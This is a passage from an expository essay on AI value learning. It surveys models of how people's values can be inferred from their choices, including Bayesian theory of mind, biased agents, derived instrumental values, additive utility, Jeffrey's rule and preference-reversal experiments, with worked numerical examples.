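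Suppose that a child does this in 80 of 100 trials. A Boltzmann model with a reliability of 1 would then give two treats a higher utility than five treats, by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The model allows for mistakes but treats them as random, so it always assigns the higher utility to the more frequent choice. More trials would only strengthen the model's support for the wrong answer. More likely, the children want more treats and can't resist pointing at what they want. Sotala notes that the researchers didn't report how the children reacted, but presumes they weren't pleased.

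Someone who looked past the behaviour would still have to decide which state of mind to record. Sotala cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Wanting is close to appetite or craving, while liking is close to the pleasure of a taste. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally neither want nor like very salty food, but they come to do both when their bodies are short of salt. They start to want the salt before they have tasted it in that state, so before they could have found out that they now like it.

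Sotala suggests that a value learner should give priority to liking, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. He presents this as a conjecture that needs more work. The idea fits the drug addict who wishes the craving would stop, but it fits less well with the person who cares who controls the Senate, since that concern need not involve any pleasure. De Font-Reaulx defines a valuation as how someone would judge an outcome, which allows for both cases. But people judge things differently when a craving is strong, so the definition leaves open whether the addict's judgement during a craving or after it should count.

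### Bayesian theory of mind

People routinely explain each other's behaviour by guessing at beliefs and desires, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled it as a calculation in which an observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible combination of beliefs and desires is, given what the person did.

De Font-Reaulx's example is a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer who already knows something of his tastes is 90% sure he wants tuna, and that the shopper has a 20% chance of misreading the cans. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each desire by the chance that someone with that desire would pick up the anchovies.

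| What he wants | Prior probability | Chance of picking up anchovies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Anchovies | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.26, the overall probability of seeing him pick up anchovies. The probability that he wanted tuna is the tuna product divided by that total, 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Seeing him pick up anchovies has lowered this probability from 90%, but he still probably wanted tuna.

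The calculation assumes that he wants exactly one of the two fish, that both are on the shelf, and that he always takes the can he believes contains the one he wants. It also assumes that when he misreads the cans he mistakes each fish for the other, and that he is equally likely to misread them whichever fish he wants. The result depends heavily on the prior. An observer who started out 50% sure that he wanted tuna would end up only 20% sure.

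The kind of mistake he might be making also matters. Suppose he buys a second can of anchovies before he has opened the first. If he reads the labels afresh each time, with a new 20% chance of error, two errors in a row are unlikely, and the probability that he wants tuna falls to 36%. But the 20% may instead be the chance that he has a lasting false belief, such as thinking that a certain brand sells only tuna. In that case he would make the same mistake every time, so the second can adds no information and the probability stays at 69%.

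### Agents with false beliefs and poor self-control

In value learning, the practice of modelling people's lasting errors largely goes back to Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

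Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. A reward delayed by *d* has a weight of 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further off, the $100 counts as about 3.2 and the $110 as about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, but when day 30 arrives they take the $100 instead.

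Evans and colleagues distinguish Naive agents with this weakness, who don't foresee their change of mind, from Sophisticated ones, who do. Their examples use a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is Naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Her path makes little sense for someone with full knowledge and good self-control. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the café, she could have kept walking. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donuts.

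Given a path, the program tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, random error and type of planning, and calculates how well each explains what the agent did. From Alice's path, it infers that she either makes many random errors or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with ordinary people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth was avoiding it.

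The second experiment left out the earlier trips and allowed for false beliefs. In Beth's version, she might not have known that the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people explained a path like Alice's in their own words, and 40 explained one like Beth's. Some wrote that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or that Beth had been heading for the noodles. The program and the participants had the same top three explanations for each path. Both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

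In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop on two trips and take Beth's longer route to the café on another. Of the 50 people, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A version of the program without time-inconsistent planning inferred that the agent preferred donuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error.

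The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't show that most people would side with the café. It does show that many people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured the donuts two to one. The 54% and 59% are less comparable than they look, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. The agents were fictional, so the experiments could test whether the program reasons as people do, but not whether either gets a real person's values right. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human judgement, and more realistic settings.

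Later researchers extended the approach to people who misunderstand how their surroundings work or who can plan only a few steps ahead. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) consider people who give feedback on a robot's behaviour while holding false beliefs about how its actions work. Someone may criticise a robot for taking a detour because they wrongly think it can climb stairs, and a system that did not account for this mistake would learn the wrong goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) also addresses the problem of separating goals from beliefs. All such methods must assume something about which errors people make, which limits how far they can separate a bias from a value.

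### Valuations and the brain

De Font-Reaulx finds strong support in neuroscience for the idea that minds calculate expected values in a common currency of subjective value. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons fired in proportion to a juice's value to the monkey, as inferred from its choices. In 2008 they reported that these responses stayed much the same when the alternative on offer changed, as expected if the neurons encode the value of the juice itself.

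The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that most findings are evidence against the view that neurons there encode economic value. In an earlier experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. That response looks more like the result of comparing the rewards than a value used to compare them. A valuable option also attracts attention and makes an animal act more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour will seem to track value.

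Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a single scale, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers of juice as they do to one 0.2 ml offer. Their response also shouldn't change when an experimenter shifts the animal's choices without changing what the juice is worth. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested the first prediction, but existing research showed that activity in these regions did change when choices were shifted in this way.

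They suggest that brains often learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found signs of this in people. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, although the rewarding one was clearly worth more. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" rather than how much each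 was worth.

Findings like these provide the independent reason for doubt that Dietrich and List's argument allows, though they cover only part of human choice. Hayden and Niv argue that the brain doesn't calculate values by default, but they accept that it may do so when it needs to, for instance to decide between two similar options.

A mentalist can also reply that a valuation doesn't have to be a number in the brain. De Font-Reaulx's definition requires only a disposition to judge, which needs no stored value. A pocket calculator has no stored answer to 347 × 29, but it is disposed to display 10,063 when someone enters the problem. Similarly, V could describe how a person would judge a scorpion in the bedroom even if no neuron stores a value for scorpions. Dietrich and List also distinguish the mind from the brain and see no need to reduce preferences to neural activity.

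This reply deals with the missing number but not with Palminteri's result. If people's verdicts on an option depend on what it was paired with when they learned about it, then the disposition is real but doesn't give each outcome a single number. The reply also brings mentalism closer to the view it opposes. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues, against Dietrich and List, that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions, which link inputs to outputs. A revealed preference theorist could accept dispositions to choose. The two views would then differ mainly in which dispositions they count, since a mentalist also includes what people would say, feel and regret. This difference still matters in practice. A three-year-old who points at the larger tray and then cries at getting two treats has shown two dispositions, and only the crying reveals which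 outcome the child values more.

### Values in how people divide up possibilities

In all the examples so far, the observer already knows which outcomes to assign values to. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities when they plan. Its example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks or feels that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different lunch than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

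According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values. The alternative view is that her categories merely reflect values she holds, or once held, elsewhere in her mind. Aronowitz accepts that view for some artificial agents. If an engineer builds one robot to trim a hedge maze and another to find its way through it, the first needs to represent the height of the hedges and the second needs only a floor plan. The engineer fixes each robot's goal first and then chooses categories to suit it.

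People's categories have other sources, including language. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Updating categories after every change of values would also take a lot of effort, so old categories can easily survive. Aronowitz found no study that tests whether former values survive in this way, as they do in Masha's case.

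The evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do, so a category can persist without expressing any value. A mentalist could say that "meat or dairy?" is just a habit, like pointing at the larger tray. Aronowitz replies that on this view, only the categories can be at fault. She imagines Zaid, who has no interest in birds but picks up bird-friendly ways of planning from his brother. She thinks these ways of planning give him some reason to start caring about birds, although she isn't sure others will find this intuitive.

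If Aronowitz is right, V is an incomplete record even when every number in it is correct. Hamza, another of her examples, always picks the option he thinks will help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes but never considers whether the glass has a visible coating, which matters far more to birds. A system that used his V to choose would buy the coated glass. Aronowitz would call Hamza ambivalent if he kept overlooking such things, so the system would be acting on only one side of his ambivalence. Her argument applies only to minds with limited time and memory, because an ideal agent could compare every possibility without grouping them first.

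## The view that values are derived from other values

Hamza cares about birds but never thinks about the coating on a window. Someone who knows that he cares about birds, and that birds fly into glass they can't see, can work out that he would want the coating. De Font-Reaulx thinks AI systems should fill most gaps in their knowledge of people's values in the same way, by deriving the missing values from each person's other values and beliefs.

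Even if a system could identify the value behind every action without error, it would still face the value generalization problem, because a person's values extend far beyond those the person has managed to communicate. Observing the person for longer would reveal more values but would not close the gap.

De Font-Reaulx points out that people value fast cars, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring a goal and the survival of the tiger, which have no obvious common ingredient. The gap would be easy to fill if people instead valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure or pain they bring.

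Another option is to predict a person's values from other people's. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard because it has data on what many other people listen to. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed predicting the treatment preferences of patients who can no longer express them. However, predictions from population data depend on precedents. Listeners choose from much the same songs, while a patient's wishes about a ventilator may depend on a daughter's wedding next month. High earners may be more likely than others to prefer opera to country music, but there is no such correlation for a situation that only one person has been in, or for an event that has never happened.

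### Deriving a value from its effects

People often predict each other's values for new outcomes. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin probably cares about his health. However, one could make the same prediction from population data, since nearly everyone dislikes scorpions indoors. An unprecedented catastrophe is a better test. Nobody has shown any attitude towards it, yet anyone can predict that people would want to avoid it, because it would destroy so much that they already value.

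De Font-Reaulx explains such predictions by the instrumental links between values. He quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no further reason for hating pain. The man values freedom from pain intrinsically and exercise for what he believes it leads to.

Let r(o) be the intrinsic value of an outcome o, and let x₁ to xₙ be the outcomes that o affects in the person's own model of the world. The value of o is then

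V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. If P stands for the person's subjective probabilities and ¬ for "not", then

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. Because the probabilities of x and ¬x add up to 1, the expression simplifies to

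Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)]

An outcome has high instrumental value if it greatly raises the probability of something the person badly wants, or greatly lowers the probability of something they badly want to avoid.

Miriam's vaccination can serve as an example again, with new invented numbers. Having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 10% with the vaccine and 30% without it, and the jab itself is worth −2 because it hurts. The impact of vaccination on flu is −100 × (0.1 − 0.3), or 20, so

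V(vaccinated) = −2 + 20 = 18

If she is already immune, the impact is zero, which leaves only the −2 for the jab.

This formula can give the wrong value if it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Suppose a hospital is about to assign Miriam to a ward and will vaccinate her only if she goes to the infectious one. The vaccine would cut her risk from 50% to 30% there, and from 25% to 5% on any other ward. Her risk is therefore 30% given that she is vaccinated and 25% given that she isn't. The formula would give vaccination a value of −2 − 5 = −7, even though the vaccine lowers her risk by 20 percentage points on every ward.

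De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces o with do(o), using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator for interventions. Imagining an intervention that brings about o leaves the probabilities of o's usual causes unchanged. In Miriam's case, holding the probability of the ward assignment fixed restores the value of 18. For the same reason, he replaces the probability of x given o with the probability that x would happen if o did.

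He doesn't discuss effects that depend on one another, and adding their values can lead to double counting. Suppose that Miriam's −100 for flu consists of −70 for the misery and −30 for a week's lost pay, and that only flu could cost her the pay. A learner that lists both flu and lost pay among the things vaccination affects will add 20 for flu and 6 for pay, then subtract 2 for the jab, to get 24. This counts the pay twice, because V(flu) already includes it.

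The same error occurs if the learner applies the formula to not having the flu and adds 30 to its value for the pay it saves. The gap between having and not having the flu then grows from 100 to 130, and vaccination again comes out at 24. The learner avoids both errors by using only intrinsic values for the effects. The misery and the lost pay each become 20 percentage points less likely, which is worth 14 and 6, so vaccination is again worth 18.

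### Working backwards from the vaccination

A learner can use the same links to infer how bad Miriam considers flu from her choice. If she gets the jab, then reducing her risk by 20 percentage points must be worth more to her than avoiding 2 points of discomfort, so flu must be worse than −10. If she would have refused a jab that caused her 25 points of trouble, then flu isn't as bad as −125. A mask that cuts her risk by 10 percentage points must then be worth between 1 and 12.5 points to her, before counting the nuisance of wearing it, even if she has never thought about masks.

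These bounds assume that she went for the jab to avoid flu. She might have wanted to protect her grandmother or satisfy her employer, so a learner would still need something like Bayesian theory of mind to weigh the possible explanations.

De Font-Reaulx worries that inverse reinforcement learning will treat vaccination as rewarding to Miriam in itself. The resulting record of her values would list 18 for "vaccinated" and no value for "flu". It would lead an AI to recommend vaccinations she no longer needs and give it no reason to offer her a mask. He partly blames the use of utility functions, which can record that Miriam values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because she values being free of flu.

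Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have to conclude that someone who gets a flu jab values the jab itself. It separates the reward function from the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states. A learner can therefore assign the reward to avoiding flu and explain the jab by its effect on the chance of catching it. To do so, it needs evidence that favours this explanation over a liking for jabs.

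Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to collect such evidence. Behaviour under one set of dynamics only partly determines the reward function, so the inferred function may fail under another. Earlier researchers had shown that observing an expert under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Observing Miriam before and after she becomes immune would help in the same way. If she gets the jab while at risk but declines it once immune, a liking for jabs does not explain both choices.

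Villin and colleagues' method lets the learner choose the dynamics under which it observes the expert. The learner first tries all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under those that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

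Their main guarantees assume that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are and which features of a situation can affect the reward. A robotics lab may be able to list those features, but nobody has a complete list for a human life. If flu were missing from the list, the learner could not correctly explain Miriam's choice.

### Adding up attributes

Multi-attribute utility theory is another way to value options that nobody has seen before. Decision analysts split each option into attributes, score each attribute and often add up the scores. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between two flats in his lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

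| Attribute | Small central flat, £800 a month | Larger suburban flat, £600 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

The tenant can score a third flat without any new judgement if its location, size and cost already have scores. But this method can also lead to double counting. Suppose the tenant adds two rows, one for a short commute and one for getting up later, and each gives the central flat +1 and the suburban flat −1. The central flat now wins by 0 to −2, although both new rows only repeat advantages of its location.

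Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of options that differ in only one attribute never depends on the other attributes. A tenant who always prefers the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location meets this condition for cost. The condition applies to the tenant's preferences, so the attributes themselves can be statistically dependent. For example, central flats may tend to cost more.

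Strong separability extends the condition to options that differ in several attributes. Suppose someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Their preferences aren't strongly separable, because the cost affects how they trade size against location. Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of scores can represent complete and transitive preferences over at least three relevant attributes if and only if the preferences are strongly separable. Infinite sets of options need a further technical condition.

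Additivity makes values much easier to learn. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and a person might value each combination differently. If the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its features, ten numbers are enough, one for the presence of each feature, with its absence scored at 0.

Choices between gambles are more demanding. Schwarz imagines someone who cares only about avoiding pain and being admired:

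| | Free of pain | In pain |
|---|---|---|
| Admired | 5 | 1 |
| Not admired | 0 | −5 |

Pain lowers an outcome's value for this person by 4 points when they are admired and by 5 when they aren't, so no single score for pain fits. A coin toss between the best and worst combinations has an expected value of 0, and a toss between the other two has an expected value of 0.5. An additive function would have to assign the tosses equal value, because each gives a 50% chance of pain and a 50% chance of admiration. The Impact formula would fail for this person in the same way, because it adds up intrinsic values.

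Schwarz suggests that when separability fails, the list of attributes may not yet capture the person's basic desires. Suppose someone wants four friends to be equally happy. If three of them are at happiness level 2, this person would rather the fourth were at 2 than at 8, but if the three are at 8, the preference reverses. Adding equality to the list might restore separability. However, additivity then becomes partly a rule for choosing attributes, and a learner can't determine in advance how many more it will have to add.

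### Preferences based on properties

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, also derive preferences from the properties of options, but they don't require the values of those properties to be added up. On their model, a person has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, and the situation determines which properties motivate them. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. When only sweetness motivates this person, they are indifferent between two sweet cakes, even if only one is healthy. Their preferences between cakes can therefore change while their ranking of combinations stays the same.

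This flexibility could let the model fit any behaviour. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once someone adds a hypothesis about which properties can matter. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can matter at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) applies its model to new options. A ranking of yoghurts doesn't cover a yoghurt that wasn't in it. But if a shopper cares only about fat, flavour and sweeteners, a new low-fat cherry yoghurt is equivalent to any other low-fat cherry yoghurt with the same sweeteners. The boldest of the paper's three methods predicts choices from a new shelf under two conditions. The yoghurts must match those on some earlier shelf in every property that matters to the shopper, and the situation must resemble an earlier one in everything known to affect which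 properties matter.

Dietrich and List prove that these predictions are correct if the explanation of the earlier choices, including what affects the shopper's motives, also holds in the new situations. The earlier choices can't guarantee this. For example, if none of the earlier shelves held luxury brands, the shopper's choices provide no evidence of whether luxury brands would change what the shopper cares about. The method also can't rank one combination of properties against another if no earlier choice bears on the comparison. A learner could fill some of these gaps by assuming separability, which means, for example, that someone who prefers healthy to sweet also prefers healthy and cheap to sweet and cheap.

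Properties alone can't explain Miriam's vaccination. Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* discusses someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but the person values being warm and dry, not the rain itself, and believes the umbrella will help. Dietrich and List's model represents the value of being warm and dry but leaves out the belief about the umbrella. Their model could therefore supply the intrinsic values in the Impact formula, but a learner would still need Miriam's beliefs to derive the value of vaccination from the value she places on avoiding flu.

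### Jeffrey's rule and Demski's argument

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory brings beliefs into the values themselves. It assigns utilities to propositions, which can leave a great deal unsettled. If A and B can't both be true, and the person thinks there is some chance that one of them is, then

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B)

Schwarz illustrates the rule with a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose Alder is worth 10 to someone and Buckeye 4, and the probabilities are 18% for Alder, 2% for Buckeye and 80% for Cedar. Given that the picnic is in Alder or Buckeye, the probabilities become 90% and 10%, so "Alder or Buckeye" is worth 9.4. Using the original probabilities as weights would give 1.88, which would make the proposition seem undesirable merely because it was unlikely.

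For Miriam, "vaccinated" covers a 10% chance of flu, worth −102 including the jab, and a 90% chance of no flu, worth −2. Its utility is −12, and the utility of "not vaccinated" is −30, so the difference is again 18.

The two approaches give different results for the hospital example. Jeffrey's rule uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which give −32 for "vaccinated" and −25 for "not vaccinated". These numbers measure how welcome each piece of news would be, and news of a vaccination would mean Miriam was going to the infectious ward. De Font-Reaulx thinks Jeffrey's framework can represent the links between Miriam's values, but his do operator adds causal information that the rule lacks.

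Jeffrey's approach doesn't require anyone to evaluate complete worlds, which Abram Demski (2020) considers a major advantage in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function assigns numbers to complete physical configurations of the universe. If people care about beauty and consciousness, such a function has to identify both from the arrangement of particles. On Demski's alternative, people assign values directly to any events they can think about, whether those events involve chairs or quarks.

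Reductive utility, as he describes it, also requires a program that can calculate the utility of any world to any accuracy. His counterexample is a button that an agent can push on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program could search a complete history for the day of the push, but the search never ends if the agent never pushes the button. An agent that values events directly needs only a probability p that it will push the button eventually. Its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 8 if p is 0.9 and falls as days pass without a push.

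A critical review published with Demski's essay objects that this works only for convenient probabilities. Suppose the agent pushes the button on day n exactly when a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps. Then p is the probability that a random program ever halts, and no program can calculate it. The reviewer also complains that Jeffrey's framework doesn't specify a language for the propositions or explain how observations should change their values. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined a point about computability with two separate points, that beliefs can apply directly to events and that utilities can too.

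The point about utilities is the most relevant to value learning, since people can judge a scorpion in the bedroom but not a complete universe that contains one. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* defends Jeffrey's framework for related reasons. An agent should be able to represent any proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself, and, unlike in Savage's theory, shouldn't have to consider events she thinks impossible.

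Utilities for incomplete descriptions have the disadvantage of mixing values with beliefs. In one of Schwarz's exercises, someone wants an invitation to a party, loses interest when they hear that Bob will be there, and wants to go again when they hear about the free beer. Their basic desires may have stayed the same.

Jeffrey's rule even lets an observer calculate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Suppose Miriam doesn't yet know whether she will get the vaccine, and her prospects as a whole are worth −16.5 to her. Since "vaccinated" is worth −12 and "not vaccinated" −30, she must think vaccination is 75% likely.

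### False beliefs and basic values

A learner that copies V therefore also copies the person's mistakes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. Suppose smoking gives him 5 points of pleasure and serious lung disease is worth −1,000. If he thinks smoking raises his risk of the disease by 0.1 percentage points, the value of smoking to him is 5 − 1 = 4. If it actually raises the risk by 10 percentage points, the corrected value is 5 − 100 = −95.

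A system that knows how the value was derived can calculate both numbers, whereas a utility function alone contains only the 4. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which number the system should act on. A system acting on −95 might refuse to buy cigarettes for someone who has asked for them, while one acting on 4 would help him damage his health, which he values far more than smoking.

A person may have no beliefs about the effects of a new technology, so the system has to supply its own forecast. The choice of forecast hardly matters for a catastrophe, because almost any sensible forecast leads to a very low value. But a technology that saved people work and weakened their friendships could be rated good or bad depending on the forecast. Even if people have settled values for work and friendship, the result might reflect the system's beliefs more than theirs.

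The calculation also needs intrinsic values to start from. Schwarz notes that any set of beliefs is compatible with any intrinsic utility function, so knowing everything someone believes won't reveal that they care about tigers. The scorpion and the flu are easy cases because nearly everyone values their health. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but the links between values don't determine how many intrinsic values there are. If people care about tigers and Liverpool's goals for their own sake, a learner has to learn each of these values separately.

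Research on how people value the welfare of others suggests that even this part of the base is complicated. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) presents a model that infers these values from people's choices. Earlier researchers had mostly used a few kinds of utility function in a few games. The new model needed more parameters, but the extra parameters improved it enough to justify the added complexity.

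A learner can also mistake an instrumental value for an intrinsic one. If Miriam minds flu only because it makes her feel ill, a learner that records flu as bad in itself will still make good predictions about vaccines and masks, but it will also inconvenience her to avoid an infection without symptoms. This is the same mistake as treating vaccination as rewarding, one step further along the chain. To discover it, the learner would have to ask her about symptomless infections or see how she reacts to one.

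## The view that one number per outcome is the wrong record

Asking Miriam about symptomless infections only helps if she has an answer. She may never have thought about them, so she may have to make up her mind on the spot, and the way someone asks could affect what she decides. Some critics of utility functions hold that people often construct preferences like this, while they are judging, rather than looking up ones they already have. They also hold that values such as freedom and security needn't share a common scale, so a person can think carefully about two options and still not rank them.

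Assigning one number to each outcome is a problem if people construct their preferences, because the same outcome may get different numbers depending on how someone asked about it. It is also a problem if values lack a common scale, since there may then be no single number to find.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for constructed preferences concerns gambling. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets like this one:

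| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money changed hands. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it, but the students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safer bet was rare, and 144 students never did it.

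Indifference doesn't explain this. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they had chosen the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they went on to reverse and 3.06 if they stayed consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could explain the results. They assumed that each student has one true preference behind both the choice and the prices, and sometimes misreports it in either task. Under this assumption, the results determine p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student truly prefers the safer bet. This product can't exceed 0.25, but all three experiments gave about 0.27 or more, so random slips can't be the whole explanation. This is a problem for a learner that uses Boltzmann choice, which treats every mistake as random.

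In the third experiment, 14 students played for money, one at a time. They went through the choices and the prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. A roulette wheel then set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student received the offer and otherwise played the bet. Under this rule, nobody can gain by naming a price above or below what the bet is worth to them. Six students still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes.

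In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose between two bets three times, and each time he took a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet his final price was 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. If he prefers more points to fewer, no single utility function can fit both his prices, which rank the second bet higher, and his choices, which rank it lower.

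Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices, fits this account. Differences in the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and differences in the possible winnings affected only what they would pay. One student said afterwards that the two tasks "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

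Standard theories assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that preference reversals come mainly from a failure of this assumption, especially from people overpricing long shots, and that cycles in people's preferences do not adequately explain them. They proposed that payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing because prices and payoffs are both amounts of money.

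The effect isn't limited to students. Tversky and colleagues mention a study on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where experienced gamblers played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the casino's customers also reversed their preferences, even with bets that lose money on average.

A mentalist can accept all of this and still believe in settled preferences. If people overprice long shots, perhaps their choices reveal what they really prefer and their prices contain an error. The interviews after the third experiment give this some support. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once the experimenter had shown how she could exploit them. The other two insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings. But the interviewer became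 increasingly directive with students who held out, so the conversation may have produced some of the revised answers.

The bets were also new to the students, whereas someone's preference for coffee over tea has had years to settle. The experiments are therefore most worrying for outcomes a person has never faced, which are the ones a value learner most needs to ask about. A system that asked people to choose between two unfamiliar technologies might learn a different ranking from one that asked how much they would pay for each.

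### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that value learners are wrong to start from preferences. A preference leaves out the reasons one option is better than another, and a learner can't predict how the person would judge something new without them. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar complaint about utility functions, but he replaces them with a set of links between values, which still produces one number per outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the process that turns values into preferences, and they don't assume that it always produces a complete ranking.

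Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. In the first stage of their model, the person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, here freedom and security. Such evaluations can be complicated. For instance, judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything already known in its field.

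In the second stage, the person commensurates these evaluations, or weighs them against each other to form a ranking. The weights depend on the context, and some pairs of options may remain unranked. In the third stage, the person uses the resulting ranking to decide what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a description of human decisions but accept that people often skip stages out of habit.

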